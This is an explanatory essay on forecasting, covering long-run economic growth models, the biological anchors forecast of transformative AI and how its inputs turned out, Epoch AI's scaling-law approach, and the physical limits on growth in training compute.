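Knowing what limited the size of ships would have only partly helped a forecaster. By the late 1850s the longest wooden warships were straining at their seams, so a naval architect could reasonably have forecast that ship size would plateau. *Warrior*'s iron hull removed that limit.

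### World growth as a series of modes

The economy as a whole presents the same choice between curves. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong:

| Doubling complete by | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it took | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

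No single exponential fits these figures. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) fits two million years of estimates with three exponential modes of growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. In his model, farming largely replaced hunting, while industry complemented farming, so the industrial revolution was the smoother transition.

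Hanson then asks what a further transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. His answers vary with the details:

- Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, suggests a shift within about fifty years to an economy that doubles in somewhere between one month and four years.
- The 2000 paper suggests, "weakly", a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.
- Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, puts the current doubling time at about fifteen years, or sixty times as fast as under farming. He adds that industry may still be speeding up towards a doubling time of six years, 150 times as fast as farming.

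The past constrains the forecast only loosely, as the last pair of figures shows. If the next mode is faster than industry by the same factor that industry is faster than farming, its doubling time is three months on the first estimate (fifteen years divided by sixty) and about fifteen days on the second (six years divided by 150). Both calculations rest on just two transitions. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a passage in which Hanson makes the forecast conditional on taking the growth modes seriously and on a new transition being similar to the old ones.

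The expected timing of the next transition depends on whether the forecaster counts calendar years or doublings of output. Two transitions in about 12,000 years come to one per 6,000 years, which would make another one this century very unlikely. But if each growth mode tends to multiply output by about 250 before the next takes over, a transition comes about once every eight doublings. With doublings every fifteen years, that is one per 120 years, a hazard fifty times as high. Davidson faced a similar choice when he counted research or computing instead of calendar years. Hanson's forecast of a transition within a century makes sense only if the forecaster counts doublings.

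In one version of the model, output is a sum of exponentials that have all been growing since the beginning. A fast one is invisible while it is small, then overtakes the rest. In a world economy of $74 trillion, an activity that produces $1 million a year and doubles every two months would match everything else after about 26 doublings, or less than four and a half years. Until shortly before then, it would barely show in the figures for world output. If the next mode starts like this, a forecaster cannot tell from past output whether it is already under way.

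### World growth as a single accelerating trend

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from a different idea of what is normal. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy. In simplified form, with *y* for world output,

growth rate of *y* = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

Here *s* reflects how much output people reinvest and how productively, and δ covers depreciation and other steady influences. Growth is exponential if the exponent *B* is zero and superexponential if *B* is positive, because a larger economy then grows faster. If *B* is positive and we leave out the shocks and δ, output follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite at a definite date.

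The reasoning behind a positive *B* is that technology, unlike workers and factories, can be used by everyone at once. If an economy doubles its workers and factories, it roughly doubles its output. If it also doubles its technology, output roughly quadruples. That leaves more to reinvest, so the economy grows faster. Roodman points out that standard models of steady growth avoid this acceleration only by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy.

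His preferred estimate of *B*, based on data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. The median date for output to become infinite is 2047, give or take sixteen years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That probability does not include the chance that the equation is wrong.

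Roodman interprets the model's infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, not as a forecast. When he adds natural resources that economic activity uses up, growth still takes off but then collapses. He concludes more broadly that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could accelerate sharply or crash.

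The model fits the long record well enough that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from the trend, but it fits poorly in the period that matters most for a forecast. For each date, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits the model only to earlier data and compares its prediction with the actual value. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are all above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and the four since 1990 are all low. If the model were right, high and low values would come in no particular order.

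The doubling times also show the slowdown. On a smooth curve that becomes infinite in 2047, with *B* at 0.55, the doubling that ended in 2019 should have taken about 13 years, but it took 19. When Roodman ends the data in 2000, the median date for the explosion is 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data delays it by sixteen years, to 2047. With DeLong's estimates up to 2000, the median date was 2022, which has passed without an explosion.

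Hanson and Roodman therefore disagree about what counts as a break in the trend. For Hanson, farming and industry were regime changes, and the fairly steady growth since the mid-twentieth century is normal within a growth mode. For Roodman, acceleration is the trend, and the steady growth may be a break from it or a long pause. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also notes that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run pattern. Neither model justifies assuming that today's growth rate will last the century, though the recent data are stronger evidence against Roodman's model than against Hanson's.

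### How much the historical data can bear

Both models rely on estimates of output for periods without economic statistics. Roodman estimates output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying a guess at the population, 4 million, by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year per person. Before 1500, he fills the gaps between estimates of income by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, whereas historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death killed much of the workforce.

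His margins of error, which he takes from a database built for climate research, are about 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000. The population histories also provide weaker confirmation of one another than independent estimates would, because their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures.

Roodman tested whether such errors matter by shifting all the figures down and then up, with the oldest moving most. The median date changed only from 2047 to 2050 with the lower figures and to 2043 with the higher ones. The choice of data mattered more. Using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950, and extending the series back to a million years ago, gives 2060. The longer series also implies a 98% chance that an economy starting where humanity did would never have taken off. Roodman suggests that either humanity was very lucky or one equation cannot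 cover the time both before and after language developed.

These tests cover the errors he thought of, within a model he had already chosen. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a similar model, concedes that the data are so poor that it is unclear whether elaborate mathematics improves on verbal argument. But the commenter defends the effort because a curve with an unspecified error term fits any history. A model that specifies its errors can be contradicted by the data, as Roodman's was for the nineteenth century and for the years since 1990.

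### How far a trend can wander without breaking

A forecaster also needs to know how large an error to expect when the trend has not changed. AI Impacts left this to a researcher's judgement when deciding which jumps were robust. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), by J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, gives a formula. It treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effect of each shock lasts, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level and does not tend to return to the old trend line.

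Suppose the shocks are independent, with standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. A forecast *τ* years ahead can go wrong in two ways. The future shocks add up, which contributes τK² to the variance of the error. The estimate of the drift is also slightly off, with variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which contributes τ²K²/m. Together,

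standard deviation of the error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

At short horizons the first term dominates and the error grows with the square root of time. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the second dominates and the error grows almost in proportion to time. With invented values of 0.15 for *K* (roughly a 15% shock in a typical year) and ten years of data:

| Years ahead | Standard deviation of the log error | Typical miss, as a factor |
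|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 3.2 |

Even if the drift never changed, there is about a 10% chance that the cost after ten years will differ from the forecast by a factor of three or more in either direction. A forecaster who treated the estimated drift as exact would put that chance at 2%, and might wrongly announce a break in the trend if the cost were three times the forecast.

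Farmer and Lafond tested their approach on 53 technologies by hindcasting, or making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what followed. Their full version also allows for correlation between one year's shock and the next. The formula is good for avoiding mistaking noise for a regime change, but it does not give the probability of one, because it treats the drift as constant and centers every forecast on the old trend.

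### Levelling off too early and too late

Two of Alexander's examples on Astral Codex Ten show that forecasters can repeatedly expect a trend to level off too early. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that additions of solar power would level off, but solar power kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon flatten out in countries where they kept falling.

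These records are embarrassing, but they contain less evidence than the number of failed forecasts suggests. Someone who predicts every year that a twenty-year trend is about to end will be wrong nineteen times before being right, but all nineteen errors come from one trend. Alexander also picked his examples because the forecasts had failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail, just as AI Impacts' trends can't show how often trends jump.

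World population broke from its long-run trend in the 1960s. Until then it had followed a hyperbola, as Korotayev (2005) notes in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended that curve and forecast, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. For most of history, new ideas had mainly allowed more people to survive. As countries grew richer, people had fewer children, so economic growth did less to increase population. Forecasters might have seen this change in birth rates in the richer countries, but not by fitting a curve more closely to the past two thousand years.

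The trend in the airspeed record broke twice, first speeding up and then stopping. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, then by 129 mph a year until 1976, and has stayed at about 2,200 mph since. Extending the latest rate in 1976 would have predicted another 1,290 mph within a decade. Alexander attributes the earlier rise to successive generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The last had no successor because nobody had enough reason to pay for one. AI Impacts' list of jumps includes the 1956 acceleration, which it counts as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, but omits the much longer halt.

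### What a base rate can supply to a prior

The count of sharp changes gives at least a rough size for the hazard. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had one or more. The records vary from a few years to several millennia, so turning this into an annual rate requires an assumption about their typical length:

| Assumed length of a typical record | Annual hazard | Chance of a sharp change within two years |
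|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.5% | 1% |
| 50 years | 1% | 2% |
| 20 years | 2.5% | 5% |

All of these figures are far below the 22% that Lindy's law gives for a seven-year-old trend. Choosing trends that seemed likely to jump should have made the hazard too high, but Grace counted only sharp changes that she noticed at a glance, in a collection assembled to find advances. The figures therefore probably miss many slowdowns and gradual bends. A forecaster worried about a plateau could reasonably use a rate several times higher, but would have to judge how much higher.

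If the estimated chance of a trend breaking is about 1% a year, seven years without a break barely lower it. In Davidson's formula, the chance of a break within two years falls only from 2.0% to 1.9%.

Past breaks also help set the mixture's other prior, which covers what follows a break. The accelerations in AI Impacts' data range from a factor of 2.4 to about 180, and the airspeed record later stopped rising. A prior that allowed growth only to halve or double would have excluded all of these changes.

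The base rate also depends on the kind of measure. The study separates features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to the purpose of the whole effort. Sixteen trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. A builder trying to set a record can often increase one feature by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was so large that her owners could not fill her holds. The rating of the best chess program, which measures overall playing strength, had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. A forecaster who applies a base rate from bridges and towers to a broad measure of performance will therefore probably expect too many jumps.

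## How much compute is enough: the biological anchors forecast and its record

Base rates drawn from ships and aircraft leave out whatever drives progress in AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around one driver, training compute. She estimated how much transformative AI would need and when a developer could afford it. She defined transformative AI as a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing the work, that the estimates were still in flux and that she had not pinned down many inputs well. Her prior is structurally informed, and forecasters can now compare several of its inputs with what happened.

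### What it took to train a brain

The human brain shows that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. It is less clear what counts as the brain's training, so Cotra took six possible answers, which she called biological anchors. She gave each one a weight and a wide probability distribution over the compute required. Epoch AI's illustrated guide to her report (2022) lists them, with requirements that assume the algorithms of 2020:

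| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from feedback that takes up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
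| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | | 10% |

Alexander's 2022 summary of the report, *Biological Anchors*, has the weights the other way round, with 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long one.

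The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds of animal life by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 operations per second for each animal, roughly the figure for a nematode worm. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's roughly 10^15 operations per second by the 10^9 seconds a person has lived by age 32. This gives 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than it took to train GPT-3. Cotra raised this anchor to 10^28 FLOP because human designs are often less efficient than nature's and training runs of about 10^24 FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

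The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight and take more steps:

- Human designs do somewhat worse than biological ones, so a model that matches the brain needs about 10^16 operations per second instead of 10^15.
- At about ten operations per parameter, such a model has 10^15 parameters.
- Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, imply that training a model of that size takes about *H* × 10^30 FLOP.

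Here *H* is the effective horizon length in seconds, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for answering trivia questions but may take years for starting a company. The medium range runs from a thousand to a million seconds. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 30,000 seconds, which gives the 3 × 10^34 in the table. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

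The overall prior is a mixture of the anchors' distributions, weighted as in the table.

### Turning a requirement into a date

Cotra then projected how much compute a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She capped all three trends, limiting spending, for example, to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

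Forecasters combine the three trends into effective compute, which Open Philanthropy's summary of a later model by Davidson defines as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, one operation counts as ten. If effective compute starts at *E* and grows by a factor of *g* a year, it reaches a requirement *R* when E × g^t = R, so

years to wait = log(R / E) ÷ log(g)

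This simplified example uses Cotra's assumptions. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so it should buy 4 × 10^17 in 2025, and $1 billion should buy 4 × 10^26. If algorithms also become four times as efficient in those five years, that compute is equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. After 2025, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, the product of 1.32 from cheaper hardware, 1.41 from higher spending and 1.32 from better algorithms. The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 7.3 powers of ten higher than the 2025 level. Effective compute grows by 0.4 powers of ten a year, so it reaches the requirement after about 18 years, in 2043.

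| Change to the example | Years after 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 2043 |
| Requirement a third as large | 17.1 | 2042 |
| Yearly growth factor three times as large (7.5 instead of 2.5) | 8.3 | 2033 |

An error in the growth factor compounds every year, unlike an error in the compute requirement. With growth unchanged, the requirement would have to be about 9,000 times smaller to bring the date forward to 2033. An error that large was quite possible, because the anchors span thirteen powers of ten. But Cotra spread her uncertainty about the requirement over that whole range and used no comparably wide range for growth.

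The full model gives later dates than the example because it includes limits that slow growth, and because some of the anchors are much higher. The model's probability of transformative AI is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### How the inputs turned out

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), relying on a report card that John Crox wrote in 2025 for Davidson's later model. That model adopted Cotra's approach and also accounted for AI systems speeding up AI research. Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's figures for growth since 2020 and its projections for the next few years.

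| Yearly growth factor | Forecast | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 (implied by the other two) | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of compute, and more or less foresaw the boom in data-center construction. They left out longer training runs, which also raised physical compute. Their large error was about algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the 30% they forecast. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute.

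This comparison may understate Cotra's error. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to 2.5, not 3.6, and measured against 2.5, physical compute accounts for almost half of the shortfall. The praise for her spending forecast also applies mainly to the steep rise she expected up to 2025. After that, she expected spending to double every two years, which is growth of 41% a year. Epoch AI estimates that spending on large training runs grew by between 26% and 151% a year from 2015 to 2022, so her later rate is near the bottom of the historical range.

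When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040. Nobody can yet say whether 2030 is right. Alexander notes that the date matches current opinion, but this is weak confirmation because many current forecasters look at the same growth in compute.

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. The next table keeps the example's starting point and ignores Cotra's limits:

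| Anchor | Years after 2025 if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year | If it grows 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| Short horizon | 12 | 5 |
| Genome | 15 | 6 |
| Medium horizon | 18 | 7 |
| Long horizon | 25 | 10 |
| Evolution | 35 | 13 |

The anchors' dates differ by 33 years at the slower rate and by less than 13 at the faster one. This helps explain why critics who attacked the strangest anchors missed the input that caused the forecast's error. Alexander adds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecaster who used only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would get almost the same median.

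He also argues that METR's results rule out the shortest horizons, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet they haven't transformed the economy. This evidence is indirect, because METR measures the length of tasks a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for useful feedback during training. A model that learned from quick feedback might still complete long tasks.

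### Why algorithmic progress is hard to measure

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her chief source was the OpenAI analysis that Davidson also used, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet. They also reported that, with hardware held fixed, software for a standard set of optimization problems had improved slightly faster over two decades than the classifiers had since AlexNet.

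| Estimate | Time for the required compute (or running time) to halve | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for transformative AI | 2 to 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, matching AlexNet | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Optimization software, 1996 to 2017 | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), computer vision | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI's figure for frontier AI, as Alexander reports it | 8 months | 3.0 times |

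Cotra slowed the Hernandez and Brown rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that does not exist yet. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in areas such as vision and language. Both arguments were reasonable, and she told readers that they might want to adjust the other way. Her adjustment accounts for only about a third of the error, because even the unadjusted rate of 1.7 was far below 3.0.

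According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the possible compute savings, while many remained at the frontier. Chess shows the same effect. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. Modern algorithms would have won that championship with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware provided far more than a 1,000-fold gain. But algorithms matter much more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old ones could not make good use of so much extra compute.

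The rate at which efficiency improves therefore depends on how it is measured. Comparing the compute that old and new methods need to reach an old result shows a smaller gain than comparing what they need to reach today's results. Cotra needed the second comparison, for a result nobody had achieved, but had data only on the first.

### Does a brain tell us anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay that Alexander's 2022 summary quotes at length. He pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that brains and chips use energy differently. Brains and chips also use computation differently, but people know less about how, and Yudkowsky thought the comparison looked plausible only because of this ignorance.

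Alexander illustrates the worry with an imaginary Victorian who wants to know when people will travel through space. The Moon already travels through space, so the Victorian takes its size as an anchor. If the length of ships doubles every eighteen years from the launch of the *Great Eastern* in 1858, a ship as large as the Moon should appear in 2052. The trend is real and the arithmetic is correct, but the size of ships has nothing to do with reaching space.

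Yudkowsky also had a precedent in the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power. In 2008 computers reached the power he had projected, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra's supporters can answer that Moravec estimated the compute needed to run such a system and overlooked the far larger amount needed to train one. That answer corrects his calculation, but it also shows that a forecaster can get the trend right and still choose the wrong threshold.

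Alexander reports in *Open Thread 422* that a reader of his blog, David Schneider-Joseph, found a similar weakness in one of Cotra's inputs. Cotra estimated how far human designs lag behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they do not reflect progress in machine learning.

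One reply is that the anchors need only set limits. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for this. If developers could fall back on something like evolution's search, 10^41 FLOP would be more than enough, and better ideas could only lower the figure. In an external review of Cotra's report (2022), Jennifer Lin questions even this limit, because nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that is small enough to search and contains one capable of reaching AGI. A developer with 10^41 FLOP might therefore have no way to use it.

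Others defended compute as the quantity to track. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, pointed out that compute for AI had grown by many powers of ten and the number of researchers by only a few powers of ten, and that researchers tend to develop new methods once they have enough compute to experiment. Yudkowsky doubted that new methods amount to a steady gain in efficiency. He argued that if they did, someone with 2006 techniques and about fifty times as much compute should have been able to match the deep learning of 2021. The researcher Mark Xu answered that each algorithm makes good use of extra compute only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly raise that point. On this view, compute can predict progress even though old methods could never have reached the current level.

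Alexander concludes in 2026 that progress has mostly followed compute and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. Yudkowsky had argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster before then. He was still right that Cotra's dates were too late, because on current trends deep learning itself looks likely to be faster than she forecast.

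This record supports the link between compute and capability much more than it supports using brains to estimate how much compute AGI needs. The growth of AI since 2020 has tested that link, but nobody can test the brain-based estimate until a transformative model exists.

### Replacing the brain with a scaling law

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that keeps Cotra's second stage but drops the biology. Its Direct Approach takes the requirement from a scaling law for language models:

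L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*L* is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *A*, *B*, α and β come from experiments. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable.

L − E measures how much the model's text differs from human text. The smaller it is, the more text a judge must read to tell the two apart. Epoch AI assumes that a model would be transformative if expert judges could not reliably distinguish its writing from a human expert's over the length of a scientific paper. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to make L − E small enough to meet that standard.

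The exponents in the scaling law are measurements, but the link between loss and scientific work depends on judgement. A human judge needs more text than an ideal judge, who would notice every statistical clue. Epoch AI calls the ratio between the two amounts of text the slowdown factor, and the compute requirement depends on it. The researchers described it as perhaps the most subjective parameter. They polled one another and settled on a median of 53, with a 70% chance that the factor lies between about 10 and 290.

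Raising the slowdown factor from 10 to 290 cuts the compute requirement by more than nine powers of ten, not much less than the whole distance between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. If a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, the published exponents imply that L − E falls with roughly the 0.15th power of compute, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute. When the judge is half as perceptive, L − E can be twice as large, so each doubling of the slowdown factor cuts the requirement about 90-fold.

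Epoch AI makes two further adjustments. It lowers the probability of small requirements, because training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It also treats the result as an upper limit, since developers may find a more efficient route than imitating human text. It therefore multiplies the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 by five sevenths. This reduces a requirement of 10^32 FLOP a hundredfold, to 10^30, though the size of the reduction is a matter of choice.

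The forecast's median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 10% chance that it arrives by 2025 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2084. The year 2025 has passed without transformative AI, which is only weak evidence against the forecast. Epoch AI says the results show where current trends lead and should not be read as its authors' overall view.

The growth estimate also relies on polls. Epoch AI starts from the rate in computer vision, 2.5-fold a year, and multiplies its logarithm by a factor for how well that rate carries over to transformative models. The median factor is about two thirds, which lowers the rate to 1.8-fold a year. Cotra made the same kind of downward adjustment, and Epoch's figure is also well below the 3.0 that Alexander now uses.

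### Parts that can be checked

Because Cotra's forecast has separate parts, Crox could find the one that failed, replace it and recalculate the date, which would be impossible with a bare statement that AGI will come around 2050. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* defended the model for this reason, arguing that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can enter a higher requirement and a different trend within the same framework.

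The same detail can make the output look better founded than it is. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation organization Apollo Research, observed that the model is overconfident because it treats the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms as single values. In the example above, a forecaster who gave tenfold yearly growth a 20% chance would have seen at least a 20% chance of meeting the medium-horizon requirement by about 2032. With growth fixed at 2.5-fold, that chance is zero. The wide range of anchors does not make up for this, because it reflects uncertainty about how much compute is required, not about the rates of progress.

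Testing a forecast by changing its inputs helps only if the right input is changed far enough. In 2022 Alexander altered most of Cotra's weights, lowered the limit on spending tenfold and reduced economic growth. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, with the compute needed halving every 1.5 years, and a slower fall in hardware prices, with a halving every 3.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, so the forecast looked robust. But the last two changes largely offset each other, raising the combined yearly growth from hardware and algorithms only from 74% to 93%, still far from the rate that later upset the forecast.

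A pseudonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, had found the weak point by reading Cotra's own account of her work. His main complaint was that the forecast depended on Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. He added, almost in passing, that she had based her estimate of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers and had spent the least time on that estimate. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions routinely do this kind of checking by challenging the core assumptions of compute-based models and comparing their predictions with outcomes.

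Such a check would also find an inconsistency in the Direct Approach. In the main text of Epoch AI's post, spending on training grows by 146% to 246% a year, but the technical specification at the end uses an average of 63%, the middle of a range the researchers had since replaced. Over ten years, growth at 63% multiplies spending by about 130, and growth at 146% by about 8,000.

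## When growth in compute and data must slow

Nobody can measure how much compute AGI would need, but people can measure much of what limits compute growth: power stations, chip factories, money and text. All of these are finite, so growth in training compute must eventually slow, and the forecaster only has to estimate when.

### The trend and its missing end

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Its earlier analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, recommended growth of four to five times a year as the baseline for forecasts, before adjusting for bottlenecks.

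The curve has no firm points at its recent end. The largest training run with a known size is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their compute, and there are no public estimates to fill the gap. If the trend held, the largest run reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check this. A forecaster who wants to know whether the trend has already broken has to look at related quantities:

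| Quantity | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center, since August 2024 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5 |
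| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4 |

These figures, all from Epoch AI, are reasonably consistent. Spending 3.5 times as much on chips with 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys 5.2 times the compute. Chip sales are the main sign of slower growth. Epoch AI notes that they grew about sixfold in 2023 and that their growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the further slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

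Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months. The current largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. Two more doublings would bring the record to 6 million by January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by then, so the trend will slow unless another site reaches 6 million.

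### Four limits, as they looked in 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. For power, it considered both a single site and a network of sites.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
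| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is a limit because a model must process many batches of data one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

The researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. Training compute would reach about that level if it grew fourfold a year for six years from the largest runs of 2024. They expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second, and they did not settle whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that the cluster would cost.

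The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, the run needed about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

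A calculation like this gives a prior informed by the structure of the problem, but it still depends on judgement. Epoch AI guessed the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each uncertain input, and how strongly the inputs move together. For example, it estimated that a single developer could own between 10% and 40% of the world's AI chips. These judgements are about smaller and more familiar things than the date of a slowdown, so other people can dispute them one at a time.

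Two years later, parts of the analysis look accurate. It identified advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in chip production, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that both limited production in 2025. The largest data centers already draw about a gigawatt, the low end of the analysis's range for a single site in 2030, and developers can build one in about two years. The world's AI chips together draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

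### How long a run can last, and how many chips it can have

Part of the growth in training compute has come from training for longer. That source has a limit, which Epoch AI derives from the cost of starting early. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start now and train for a long time, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* a year, a run of *L* years that ends on a fixed date is worth

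L × g^(−L), which is largest when L = 1 / ln(g)

If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, *g* is 4.05 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. The length of frontier runs has been growing 1.4-fold a year. On that trend, they reach the best length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

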